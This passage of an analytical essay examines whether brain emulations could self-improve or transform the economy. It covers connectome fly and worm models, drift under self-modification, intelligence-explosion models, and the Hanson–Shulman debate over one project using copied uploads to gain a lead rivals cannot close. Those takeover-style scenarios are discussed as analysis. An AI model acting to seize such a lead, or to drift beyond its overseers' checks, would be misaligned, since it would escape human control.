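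Critics objected that a trained controller can make a fly body walk no matter which brain is attached. Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington released a paper on a project it had begun in December. The team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly and trained a network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked like a real one. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that a random network might have done as well as Eon's fly brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

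One way to test whether the wiring matters is to scramble it and see whether the simulated fly still copes. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, using a different model that has 172,433 neurons and includes the fly's nerve cord. They connected it to a body with fixed rules instead of trained controllers. Twenty simulated flies searched for 32 odour sources behind walls and reached 95 percent of them. When the researchers shuffled the connections, keeping the number and type of connections each neuron had, the flies reached 18 percent. When they kept the original wiring but replayed leg commands without sensory input, the flies reached 2 percent. The wiring therefore accounts for some behaviour, at least for finding the source of a smell.

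The best-known worm model, BAAIWorm, has more realistic neurons, each divided into compartments. Its makers adjusted the connections until the neurons behaved like those in recordings, then placed the network in a virtual body with 96 muscles, surrounded by fluid and a gradient of food. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the model reproduces the worm's movements, and altering its synapses changes how it moves. That page gives the network 302 neurons, as many as the real worm has, but *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) reports that the working brain model has 136, with 1,901 connections between them.

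That study used BAAIWorm to control a robot. One trained network turned camera images into currents for the worm's sensory neurons, and another turned the voltages of its motor neurons into robot movements. The worm's connections stayed fixed, so all the learning took place outside the worm.

Progress on simulating worms has been slower than their small size would suggest. In 2011 Dalrymple, a researcher trying to simulate the worm, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. It was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025). One reason, according to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, is that researchers have collected data on the worm's wiring, molecules and activity from different animals. No existing worm model copies a particular worm.

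### Teaching a model fly

By late 2026 a few fly models could learn something. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) started from the Berkeley model and let one type of synapse change, the 18,674 connections from neurons that encode smells to neurons that make the fly approach or avoid them. Under the learning rule, a connection weakens if its smell neuron is firing when dopamine arrives. The model has no sense of pain, so Asis delivered punishment by activating 12 dopamine neurons directly.

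After 30 pairings of a smell with punishment, the approach neurons' response to that smell fell from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3. Their response to an unpunished smell changed much less. The model then learned to avoid a second smell about 85 percent as strongly as an untrained model would, and kept 88 percent of what it had learned about the first. In another test, a rule that also strengthened connections when dopamine came before the smell let a simulated fly unlearn and relearn the same lesson four times, while the simpler rule let it do so only once.

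This is real learning on a real wiring diagram, but the whole course took only nine seconds of simulated time, at 0.3 seconds per pairing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* grades emulations partly by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years, and requires even a minimal emulation to grow and prune its connections. Asis's fly changes only the strength of existing connections, using a rule its author wrote.

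Asis also had to adjust the brain before it could learn. With the wiring as recorded, almost every smell triggered the same response. To make the responses differ, Asis reversed the effect of 44 neurons and multiplied the strength of another class of connection by eight. When Asis multiplied it by six instead, the fly learned about half as much about the first smell and about a quarter as much about the second.

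Minnick and colleagues ran into a similar problem. In their unadjusted fly model, training on one smell weakened the response to every smell equally. The effect became specific to the trained smell only after they cut the output of one class of neuron to 15 percent of its original strength.

Adjusting a model until it learns can also mislead its makers. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tried 200 combinations of values for properties of the fly's neurons that nobody has measured. The model learned well with 95 of them. The real wiring did better than the comparison wiring in 88 percent of those 95, but in only 51 percent of all 200. Imaging of living flies pointed to the kind of values with which the model with real wiring mostly learned badly. A team that had kept tuning until the model learned would have settled on the wrong values and taken the model's success as confirmation that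 they were right.

Human emulations would depend on learning far more than flies do. Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring largely fixes what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. Assessing the year's many fly demonstrations, Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

A frozen human emulation might resemble Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost the ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. Unlike a frozen emulation, he could still learn new physical skills. The emulation's owner might use it for short tasks by restarting it from the same saved state each time. It could not do research, because it would forget its discoveries by the next day.

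### Why a wrong rule would act like a drug

Suppose the makers of a human upload include plasticity but get one constant slightly wrong. Synapses of the same type share molecular machinery, so the error would affect all of them all the time. A daily medicine is similar, because it acts on one kind of receptor wherever that receptor occurs. Common antidepressants change how people respond to emotional events, and benzodiazepines impair the formation of new memories, yet people taking them can usually talk and reason normally. The brain's moment-to-moment signalling seems harder to disrupt, since some patients can still think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue.

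Asis's learning rule shows how a small error can grow. After each trial, weakened synapses recover 1 percent of the way to their original strength, so the fly slowly loses what it has learned. If r is this recovery rate, the share of the change that remains after n trials is

(1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.01, 99 percent remains after one trial, 74 percent after 30 and 5 percent after 300. If the modeller had used 0.02 by mistake, the figures would be 98 percent, 55 percent and 0.2 percent. A brief test would hardly distinguish the two models, but after 300 trials the first would retain about 20 times as much as the second.

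An upload with such an error might pass an interview with its family and then change over several months of its own time, which could be years of calendar time for a slow upload.

The comparison with medicine understates the risks in two ways. People often recover when they stop taking a drug, but an upload running on a wrong learning rule stores what it learns in its synapses. Correcting the rule would not correct those memories, so its makers might have to restore an earlier saved state and lose everything since. A wrong value can also produce activity that no healthy brain shows. In the unadjusted model of Minnick and colleagues, a faint smell made 68 percent of the smell-encoding neurons fire, and 67 percent were still firing after the smell had gone. In a living fly, 5 to 10 percent of these neurons respond to a smell.

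### Changes that need no theory

Once an upload can learn normally, its owner can try the simplest kind of self-modification. Changing its speed or returning it to a rested state requires no knowledge of the brain, but doesn't make the upload more intelligent. Imitating a drug might make it more intelligent, if the model includes the chemical signals the drug acts on. Many models leave these signals out, so their makers would have to add them first.

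The gains would probably be small, judging by existing drugs and electrical stimulation, which are better at correcting a problem than at improving a healthy brain. Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate help tired people stay alert, but rested, healthy adults usually improve only slightly on tests of memory and attention. Electrodes deep in the brain can relieve the tremor of Parkinson's disease, while weak currents through the scalp have given healthy people small and inconsistent benefits.

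This evidence may understate what an upload's owner could do. A pill reaches the whole brain and most of the body, and its dose is limited by side effects on organs that an upload does not have. In software, an owner could strengthen one kind of receptor in one region for ten minutes and then undo the change. People with much the same kinds of neurons also differ widely in memory and reasoning, so some arrangements of those neurons work better than the average brain's, but finding them would be difficult.

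### Trial and error on copies

An owner who understood nothing about intelligence could still change an upload at random, test it, and keep any change that helped. Altering individual synapses this way would be hopeless, since there are 170 trillion of them and one synapse makes no measurable difference. Random changes to the model's general settings, such as the strength of each type of receptor, would be more practical.

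Say there are 200 such settings, and the owner tries moving each one slightly up and slightly down. That makes 400 changes to test. A useful change might improve performance by a fifth of a standard deviation, a respectable result for a drug. On the earlier estimate for trials on identical copies, detecting an effect of that size takes about 40 runs per change. With one hour of work per run:

400 changes × 40 runs × 1 hour = 16,000 hours

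One machine running at human speed would take almost two years and cost about $2.1 billion at current rents. At a thirtieth of human speed, it would take 55 years and cost $62 billion. Testing every pair of settings would take 3.2 million hours at human speed, or more than 360 years.

Even if none of the 400 changes helped, about ten would appear to by chance, so the owner would have to repeat the promising tests. Some changes would raise test scores but damage something the test didn't measure, such as patience or judgement about people. An hour is also too short to reveal any effect on long-term learning, where the most valuable improvements may lie.

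The search could still succeed. If ten changes each added a fifth of a standard deviation and their effects added up, the upload would gain two standard deviations, enough to lift an average person into the top 2 or 3 percent. However, the effects of drugs rarely add up this way, and anyone chosen for uploading would probably be near the top already. An excellent upload might become an outstanding one, but at 650 times the price of a human professional, the upload would still be poor value for most work.

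Some changes would affect the upload's willingness to accept more of them. For example, a change that made it slightly bolder might also make it more willing to approve another change of the same kind. Each version could be content with the next, yet after a few thousand steps the result might be reckless or unable to function.

Comparing each version with its predecessor would not catch gradual drift. If each change shifted boldness by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the owner would need about 16,000 runs per version to notice, even with identical starting states. After 300 such changes, the total shift would be three standard deviations, and the owner could detect it in a handful of runs by comparing the latest version with the original. It would probably be safest to store the original, wake a copy of it at intervals, and let that copy decide whether its successors have gone wrong.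 Early versions could also make the changes, so that no upload operated on itself. This supervision would take a long time with a slow upload, because the copy would need to get to know its successor.

### Adding and replacing parts

In March 1999 Billy Brown and Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about what the first upload could do to its own brain. Brown saw no reason to worry about a lone upload. He thought the brain was a huge tangle of neural networks that one person was unlikely to improve vastly. He also thought that by the time the upload had finished its first primitive modification, it would have "lots of uploaded company".

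Yudkowsky thought the brain would be even harder to understand than Brown supposed. He wrote that looking at individual neurons would be like trying to grasp the spirit of a work of art by examining it pixel by pixel. But he expected an upload to understand the brain eventually, and described how he would go about it himself.

He would leave the inner workings of each brain region alone and study the signals that pass between regions, which he hoped would have a simpler format. Then he could process those signals further, connect a new module to them, or replace a whole region. He would also retrain the visual cortex, which scientists understand relatively well, to represent neurons instead of light, so that he could perceive brain circuits as easily as other people perceive objects. He would use that ability to look for parts of the brain that work by searching through possibilities, and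 give those parts more computing power. He would keep backups and operate on a duplicate.

Research since then gives this plan some support. The worm-controlled robot and Brunton's walking fly both show that a trained network can exchange useful signals with neurons that nobody fully understands. The same training might connect an upload's brain to a calculator or a database. But in those experiments the trained network may have produced most of the behavior. An upload with a calculator attached to its brain could do much the same things as a person with a calculator on the desk, but would have quicker access to it.

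Retraining the visual cortex is more speculative. In people blind from birth, this region responds to touch and language, so it can serve other functions. But it adapts most readily in childhood, and an adult upload might need years of subjective time to learn to see neurons, which could be centuries of calendar time if it ran slowly.

Replacing a brain region could make an upload faster even if it added no intelligence. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, is a good candidate. The human-sized cerebellum simulated on Japan's K computer had 68 billion neurons, about four fifths as many as a whole brain, but only about 3 percent as many synapses. If a small artificial controller took over its job, the 44,000-chip machine would avoid about four fifths of the memory traffic caused by neurons. The upload's estimated speed would rise from 0.7–1.3 times human speed to roughly 1.1–2.6 times.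 The machine would still need almost as much memory, and so nearly as many chips. A few people have lived without a cerebellum, but usually with clumsy movement and impaired speech, so the replacement would have to do more than keep a virtual body upright.

Yudkowsky also replied to Brown that he expected the first upload to run at days or even years per second, which would leave little time for others to join it. If the first useful modification took ten years of thought, an upload running at a day per second would finish it in about an hour. At human speed it would take ten years, and at a thirtieth of human speed it would take 300. If a rival team were two years behind, the slowest upload would have had only 24 days of thinking before a second upload joined it. Brown was therefore right about slow uploads, though most of their company would be human, because neuroscientists would be studying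 the upload from outside the whole time.

### Redesigning the mind

An upload would probably need someone to redesign it before it could become far more intelligent than any human. Chalmers divides the argument for an intelligence explosion into three premises: people will build machines as intelligent as humans, machines more intelligent than any human will soon follow, and those will soon lead to machines far beyond human intelligence. A working upload would establish only the first premise. Copying a brain more accurately cannot establish the second, which is why Chalmers doubts that emulation is an extendible method.

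Kaj Sotala's 2012 survey *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* gives reasons to expect more. Besides speed and copying, it lists the ability to improve one's own algorithms, design new mental modules and alter one's own motivation. All three are open to an upload in the sense that its owner can change any stored value, but using them requires knowing what those values do. The makers of an AI system at least chose its architecture and training method. Nobody wrote down the brain's algorithms, and a scan does not separate them from a lifetime of memories.

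Brown expected AI systems modelled closely on the brain to improve exponentially, but along a "much flatter" curve than systems with a structure people could understand. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that good documentation of how the modules connect would help, because designers could then add new modules without understanding the old ones. The makers of an upload would have to do experiments to work out those connections and document them themselves.

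If they succeeded, the effect would depend largely on speed. Chalmers gives an example in which each generation of machines takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The doubling of speed makes the growth explosive, as in Solomonoff's argument. Without it, intelligence would double about every 15 years. If the machines ran at a constant thirtieth of human speed, it would double about every 440 years.

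### How quickly the work gets harder

That example assumes that each improvement takes as much thought as the last. Sandberg (1999) questioned this assumption in *Re: Paths to Uploading*, two months before the exchange about uploads, when Brown was arguing that the first human-level AI would improve itself beyond human reach within days. Sandberg asked whether, if building an AI of a certain intelligence takes effort E, building one twice as intelligent takes half of E, E, twice E, or E squared. If the difficulty rises faster than the ability to deal with it, progress slows even as the AI gets smarter.

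A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose each step doubles an upload's ability to do this research, and each step needs k times as much effort as the one before. If the first step takes time T, then n steps later a step takes

T × (k/2)ⁿ

When k is less than 2, each step is shorter than the last, and an endless series of steps takes a finite time, T/(1 − k/2). When k is exactly 2, every step takes equally long and ability grows exponentially. When k is more than 2, the steps get longer. If "E squared" means the effort grows with the square of intelligence, then k = 4.

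The table assumes that the first doubling takes ten years of thought, which is probably generous for a lone upload.

| k | First three steps at human speed | All steps at human speed | All steps at 1/30 of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 2.5 and 0.6 years | 13 years | 400 years |
| 1 | 10, 5 and 2.5 years | 20 years | 600 years |
| 1.5 | 10, 7.5 and 5.6 years | 40 years | 1,200 years |
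| 2 | 10, 10 and 10 years | No limit | No limit |
| 4 | 10, 20 and 40 years | No limit | No limit |

Running slowly multiplies T by 30 but leaves k unchanged. If k were below 2, a slow upload could therefore start an intelligence explosion in principle, but the first step alone would take 300 years. With k = 4, a fast upload would get through its early steps quickly, but its progress would still slow down.

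Nobody knows what k is for a human brain. It might be low at first, if evolution left some obvious improvements that biology could not reach, and rise once people had made them. The search through 200 settings above gets harder in a similar way, since testing single changes takes less than two years at human speed and testing pairs takes centuries. The threshold of 2 also assumes that doubling intelligence doubles the ability to do this kind of work, which Sandberg questioned. If it raised that ability only 1.4 times, the steps would shorten only when k was below 1.4, and the series with k = 1.5 would slow down.

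The model leaves out everyone except the upload. Sandberg pointed out that an AI as intelligent as a human might think more slowly than a human, so its makers would get a better AI sooner by employing people. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, fewer than 500 people now work directly on brain emulation. One more researcher at human speed would add about 0.2 percent to a team of 500, and an upload at a thirtieth of human speed would add less than 0.01 percent. If doubling the upload's ability were as useful as doubling the number of uploads, it would need about 14 doublings to contribute as much as the 500 people. Until then, humans would do most of the work of improving it and would mainly determine the pace.

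## From a few uploads to a changed economy

Uploads could change the economy without becoming cleverer if each cost less to run than a human worker earns. Companies would then copy them in large numbers, and factories could produce skilled labour as they now produce computers. Hanson has argued since 1994 that this would transform the world very quickly. Shulman replied in 2008 that a single project might use the same advantage to pull far ahead of everyone else.

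### How copying would lower wages

Hanson explained the mechanism in 1994 with an uploaded contract lawyer. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living, even while it repays the loan for its computer. As long as contract lawyers earn more than that, someone has a reason to make another copy. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so their pay falls until

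wage = hardware cost per hour of thought + the least a copy will accept for everything else

Human lawyers who cannot live on that wage leave the profession, although more contract lawyers are working than before.

In *Book Review* (2016), a review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Alexander describes subsistence for an upload as the minimum it takes to rent the hardware. An upload on 44,000 chips would need about $130,000 an hour at current rents. Copies that expensive could not undercut a lawyer who charges $200 an hour, so they would not affect wages.

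Once uploads were cheap, they would compete for many kinds of work at about the same time. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson pictures jobs as a landscape. The high ground is work that people do much better than machines, and the sea is work that machines do better. As machines improve, the sea rises. So far it has covered a little shoreline at a time and made much of the remaining land more valuable. Cars ruined saddle makers, for example, but raised the pay of machinists and designers. Uploads would have roughly the same mix of abilities as people, so most jobs would lie on one wide plateau that a small further rise would flood.

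Jobs differ in pay, so the plateau is less flat than pictured. An upload just cheap enough to replace a $200-an-hour professional would still cost ten times too much for a $20-an-hour job. At recent rates of price decline, closing that gap would take about six more years if the cost of running an upload fell as fast as the price of computer arithmetic, or 27 years if it fell as fast as the price of memory.

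Hanson's 2008 blog post "Emulations Go Foom" describes how the change might begin. The first team to succeed has a sane, cooperative upload that costs too much to sell. It tries many ways of simplifying the model, checking each time that the upload stays sane. Hanson expected early simplifications to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude and later savings to be small and hard to find. The team starts selling when the cost falls well below the wages of some profession, though regulators and customers may take months or years to accept the product. He conceded that an upload costing more than any human wage, after allowing for its speed, would have little direct value.

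### Where Hanson's growth figures come from

Hanson's best-known forecast is that the economy would grow 60 to 250 times as fast as it does now, with output doubling in a week to a month. He derives these figures from economic history, so they would be the same for any invention that started a new era.

By Hanson's account in IEEE Spectrum, the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million during some two million years of hunting and gathering, doubling about every 250,000 years. After people took up farming, the population of farmers doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years, another 60 times as fast. Hanson assumes that the next jump would be of similar size.

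Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, however, and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks. The published range of a week to a month fits better with an earlier paper. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two models to estimates of world output over two million years. The first simply adds together four economies, each growing at its own steady rate. The second uses three, and combines an old economy x with a new one y by the formula

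output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The number a sets how abruptly the new economy takes over. If a is 1, the old and new economies add up. The best fit was 2.4 for the change to farming, which was fairly sharp, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which was very gradual.

| Model | Doubling times of past eras | Predicted doubling time of the next era |
|---|---|---|
| Three eras with adjustable transitions | 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
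| Four eras added together | 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years | 18 days to 4 years |

In the three-era model, industry's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years, and the economy has not yet fully reached that rate. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 gives about five weeks, and dividing it by 250 gives about nine days, a range close to the published one.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson prefers the three-era version, but it fits only slightly better, with an average error of 1.7 percent against 1.8 percent. In the four-era version, the Industrial Revolution counts as two smaller jumps. If the next jump is like one of those, output would double every year or every four years, which is still extraordinarily fast but far slower than every few weeks.

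The three-era model has also predicted recent growth badly. In the model, the old and new economies contribute equally in 2020. Its formula implies that output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by then, with growth still accelerating. According to Open Philanthropy, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. The model also implied that the next era would arrive by 1976 or 1996 if industry produced as many doublings as farming or hunting had.

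The early data are also thin. Hanson's figures for the time before 10,000 BC rest on two population estimates from genetics. In a reply to the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a researcher who has modelled the same history thought the data so poor that elaborate mathematics might add little to a verbal debate. Two or three past jumps show that growth can speed up enormously, but they are too few to predict the size of the next jump and give no reason to think uploads would cause it.

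### Why copied workers might speed up growth

Hanson has separate reasons for expecting uploads in particular to raise growth. A factory can make an artificial worker much faster than parents and schools can produce a human one, and he thinks this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. Computers also get cheaper faster than the economy grows, so a workforce made of computers would get cheaper too. Finally, a growing economy would buy more computers, which should speed up their improvement. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* offers some support, noting that output could double much faster than every 10 to 20 years only if fertility changed radically or machines replaced human labour.

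*The Age of Em* adds an estimate based on manufacturing. Hanson estimates that a factory or machine shop today takes one to three months to make machines worth as much as those it contains. He also cites a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He chose a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book, based on these figures and the historical pattern. At that rate, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

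On Econlib in June 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks slow real production, including zoning, natural resources and suitable land, and that people would have to do any essential task that uploads did badly. He gave the historical argument even less weight because, he said, almost all fantastic claims turn out to be false. He wrote that he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate.

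Caplan would be amazed if growth doubled. Doubling growth of about 3 percent a year would add three percentage points, which would just pass the growth test set earlier if it lasted ten years. Hanson's forecast would pass that test even if doubling the economy took 50 times longer than he predicts, because output would then double every four years, or grow 19 percent a year.

The chip industry gives a more relevant measure of how fast people can build computers. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This growth took one of the largest investment booms in history, and it is still seven times slower than Hanson's monthly doubling. Part of it came from better chip designs and from buyers outbidding others for factory space.

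Electricity is a good example of the bottlenecks Caplan had in mind. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, an upload on 44,000 chips would need 49 megawatts, and a million uploads would need about 14 times as much electricity as the world generates. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power for one upload would cost almost $4,000 an hour, so even with free chips it could not compete with a professional who charges $200 an hour. An upload might use less power because much of each chip's arithmetic capacity would sit idle, but it would have to use about 20 times less to match the professional's fee.

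Money would also limit growth. Suppose an upload works around the clock, reset to a rested state when necessary, and its owner spends all its earnings on hardware for more copies. At $200 an hour, it earns $1.75 million a year. Ignoring electricity and upkeep,

doubling time = 0.69 × hardware cost / yearly earnings

With $1.1 billion of chips per upload, the population would take about 450 years to double, and the chips would wear out long before then. Doubling every year would require hardware that costs no more than $2.5 million per upload, and doubling every month would require hardware that costs no more than about $210,000.

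In 2008 Hanson guessed that the first upload might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. At 2025 chip prices, the first copy would cost several hundred times more than a few million dollars. His growth forecast assumed his lower prices, and it is much less plausible at today's hardware prices.

A reader of Caplan's criticism asked what the uploads would produce and for whom. Hanson replied that they would mostly make what they needed to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings. Human investors who owned part of that economy could become very rich, but much of the measured growth would consist of more computers running more uploads.

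### One project that copies its best researchers

Shulman posted *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* on the same day in November 2008 as Hanson's account of competing firms. He agreed with Hanson that uploads would first become useful when they cost less than skilled workers, but expected their owner to use them to improve emulation itself. A project that had needed thousands of people could copy its best researchers instead of hiring more. The copies would make the emulation more efficient, so the same computers could run more copies, which would make further improvements.

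Shulman wrote s for the number of researcher-years already spent on improving the emulation, h for the amount of hardware, and e for the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run. The stock of research then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

and e rises as s grows. If e doubles whenever s doubles, the stock doubles at regular intervals. If e rises more slowly than s, each doubling takes longer than the last. For example, if e rises with the square root of s, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. If e rises faster than s, the doublings come sooner and sooner.

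Shulman added that ten times the hardware needed for steady growth would set off an immediate explosion. In the simplest version of the model, extra hardware shortens every doubling by the same factor, so it cannot turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. Before the slowdown mattered, though, it could still compress decades of research into weeks, and that would be enough for Shulman's purpose.

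He expected a government that understood the technology to seize it and devote much of the country's computing power to it. A private firm might get its hardware more quietly, by selling books, music and games that uploads had made, or by approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives.

Hanson objected that owning uploads would not make research cheaper for their owner. If a project could rent out an upload engineer for $200 an hour, using the engineer for its own research would cost it $200 an hour in lost income, the same as hiring one. James Miller, an economist in the discussion, added that a rival expected to make a profit could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman replied that selling uploads would expose the design and bring in competitors, so keeping them for research might be worth more.

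Hanson's point holds for the first few thousand uploads, because hiring them out would hardly affect wages. It is weaker for a million, because if one owner offered that many engineers for hire at once, their price would collapse, and the owner would lose little income by keeping most of them.

They also disagreed about secrecy and loyalty, and Hanson compared some of Shulman's comments to paranoid rants. Hanson thought the leading project could hardly be much more than a year ahead, because ideas leak and there are few ways to emulate a brain. He doubted that copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideological movements split. Shulman pointed out that governments have kept military secrets for long periods. He argued that a project could scan people for their loyalty as well as their skill, test copies exhaustively, and regularly return them to a saved state before their values drifted.

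### How many uploads the world could run

Shulman wrote in his post that a government could immediately run "many millions of copies" of an upload at human speed, because running one would cost less than a high-end wage. This step got little attention in the later argument about loyalty and war. Neither the cost nor the number is realistic for an early upload.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026, equivalent to 40 million H100s, could run at most 2,000 uploads. This assumes that pruning reduces the requirement to 20,000 H100s per upload. Without pruning, each upload would need about 44,000, and the maximum would be about 900 uploads.

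The chip count agrees fairly well with other estimates. djbinder's figure for the end of 2025 is 18 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that the industry had sold 20 million and was operating 16 million. If the number in operation kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach about 53 million by the end of 2026, enough for about 1,200 unpruned uploads. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit arithmetic, whereas an upload's size depends on memory.

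No single project has all these chips. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have held 38 uploads, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together fewer than about 90. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the United States government took over the same share of the 2026 chips and used them only for uploads, it could run about 645. Renting those chips at current rates would cost about $735 billion a year, while human professionals could supply the same number of hours for $1.1 billion.

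The table shows the effect of reducing the number of chips an upload needs. It uses a stock of 40 million chips at $2.95 an hour each and assumes that each upload runs at human speed. The last column shows how long the uploads would take to do 10,000 researcher-years of work if they could divide it perfectly. That is roughly as much work as 2,000 people could do in five years.

| Chips per upload | Cost per person-hour | Uploads on all the world's chips | Time to do 10,000 researcher-years |
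|---|---|---|---|
| 44,000 | $130,000 | 900 | 11 years |
| 20,000 | $59,000 | 2,000 | 5 years |
| 4,400 | $13,000 | 9,100 | 13 months |
| 68 | $200 | 590,000 | 6 days |
| 15 | $44 | 2.7 million | 33 hours |
| 4 | $12 | 10 million | 9 hours |

Shulman's argument begins to apply once a copy costs about $200 an hour to run, when it becomes cheaper than a new employee. At that price, even a tenth of the world's chips could run 59,000 researchers, far more than any emulation project would employ. For many millions of copies to run, the cost would have to fall to roughly $10 to $50 an hour.

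A government willing to lose money could start sooner. It could match a staff of 2,000 using a tenth of the world's chips if each upload fit on 2,000 chips, which would cost $5,900 an hour. Human staff would still be far cheaper, so the government would need another reason to use uploads, such as secrecy or a shortage of experts.

Getting from $130,000 to $200 requires a 650-fold reduction. The most drastic pruning djbinder considers, deleting the weakest 90 percent of synapses, would give only a tenfold reduction. djbinder also discusses distillation, training a smaller network to imitate the upload. If that worked as well as Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's useful computing suggests, an upload might need only 15 chips. djbinder could not say how much cheaper distillation would make an upload, and doubts that the smaller network would develop over months or years as the original person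 would.

The knowledge needed to make an upload's software much more efficient might also make self-modification possible. Yudkowsky objected to Hanson in 2008 that anyone who could make an upload a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would know enough to improve its mind. That seems too strong, because engineers can discover that a detail doesn't matter by removing it and testing the result, without learning how to make someone cleverer. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger for replacing whole brain regions with simpler programs, which would require much more understanding. Cheaper chips would lower the cost of running an upload without adding to anyone's knowledge of the brain.

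### How much extra researchers would achieve

Even a huge staff of uploads might make progress more slowly than its size suggests. *The Age of Em* argues that extra research funding usually brings a much less than proportional increase in progress, and cites work on farm research. Alexander looked up the study and found that it related crop productivity to government funding and did not try to cover other fields or private funding. He added that private research often has much larger effects than public research, so he considered the study weak support for a general claim.

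Hanson gave broader reasons in a later defence of the book. He argued that most innovation comes from people who make and use things, outside formal research. If progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, countries would be investing far too little in research, and those that spent more should grow much faster, but there is little sign of this in the data. He wrote that where economists have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress seems to rise more like the square root of their number.

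Under the square-root rule, adding 900 uploads at human speed to an emulation project with 2,000 human researchers would make it only 1.2 times as fast. At $200 an hour, the world's chips could run 590,000 uploads, which would make the project about 17 times as fast and reduce a decade of work to seven months. Diminishing returns therefore weaken Shulman's argument but don't defeat it. The shortage of chips weakens it far more while uploads remain expensive.

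If the leader were a year ahead, as Hanson thought possible, those 590,000 uploads could do 17 years of ordinary research before a rival had any uploads. That might well meet the test, which requires a lead that no coalition of rivals could overcome for two years. With 900 uploads, the leader would gain about ten weeks of extra progress in the same year.

### Investment before uploads are cheap

Miller's own post, "Billion Dollar Bots", assumes that the first upload will be expensive. He thought prestige would persuade some firm or rich individual to make one at a loss. The upload would probably be slow, perhaps taking ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. The buyer could rent a computer instead of owning one, since $300 million could pay for 1,000 hours on about $3 billion worth of hardware, enough to prove that the upload worked.

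His arithmetic still holds up. At late-2026 prices, $300 million would rent about 100,000 H100s for 1,000 hours, while buying them would cost $2.6 billion. In that time, an upload running at a tenth of human speed would do about 100 hours' worth of human thinking.

Miller expected this demonstration to change the world long before uploads did much work. Everyone would see computers getting cheaper and conclude that uploads would eventually dominate the economy. Governments would then spend trillions on emulation projects. He feared that the American and Chinese militaries would each take risks to get ahead, although both would prefer to go slowly. Hanson answered that people need not see the technology as a race with one winner.

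Miller's scenario can work even if the first upload is slow, expensive and impossible to improve, but it depends on how soon investors expect cheaper ones. Suppose exclusive rights to a cheap upload would be worth $5 trillion on the day it reached the market, a conservative reading of Hanson's "many trillions", and a project has a 1 percent chance of winning them. With returns discounted at 10 percent a year, that chance is worth about $11 billion today if uploads become competitive in 16 years, as the trend in arithmetic implies. Hanson predicted that dozens of groups would try once such a project cost less than $1 billion, and a potential return worth $11 billion would give them good reason to. If memory doesn't become cheap enough for 75 years, the same chance is worth only $39 million today, and any patents would have expired decades before uploads became competitive.

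Governments that cared about military power might invest anyway, but a demonstration would not prove that cheap uploads were close. The Shuttle flew for 30 years, and investors still did not believe that spaceflight was about to become cheap.

### If uploads stay slow, expensive or unimproved

High cost would weaken the case for a transformation the most. While an upload costs more than the people it might replace, wages can't start to fall and Shulman's research staff can't start to grow. Miller's investment boom could still happen, but it would fade if uploads stayed expensive.

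An upload running at a thirtieth of human speed needs 30 hours of computer time for each hour of work, so it would have to fit on about two H100s to cost less than $200 per person-hour. If memory became that cheap, copying the upload could lower wages even at that speed for work that comes in large, separate batches and can wait, such as translating archives. Wages for teachers, surgeons and negotiators would fall less, because they have to work at the speed of the people around them.

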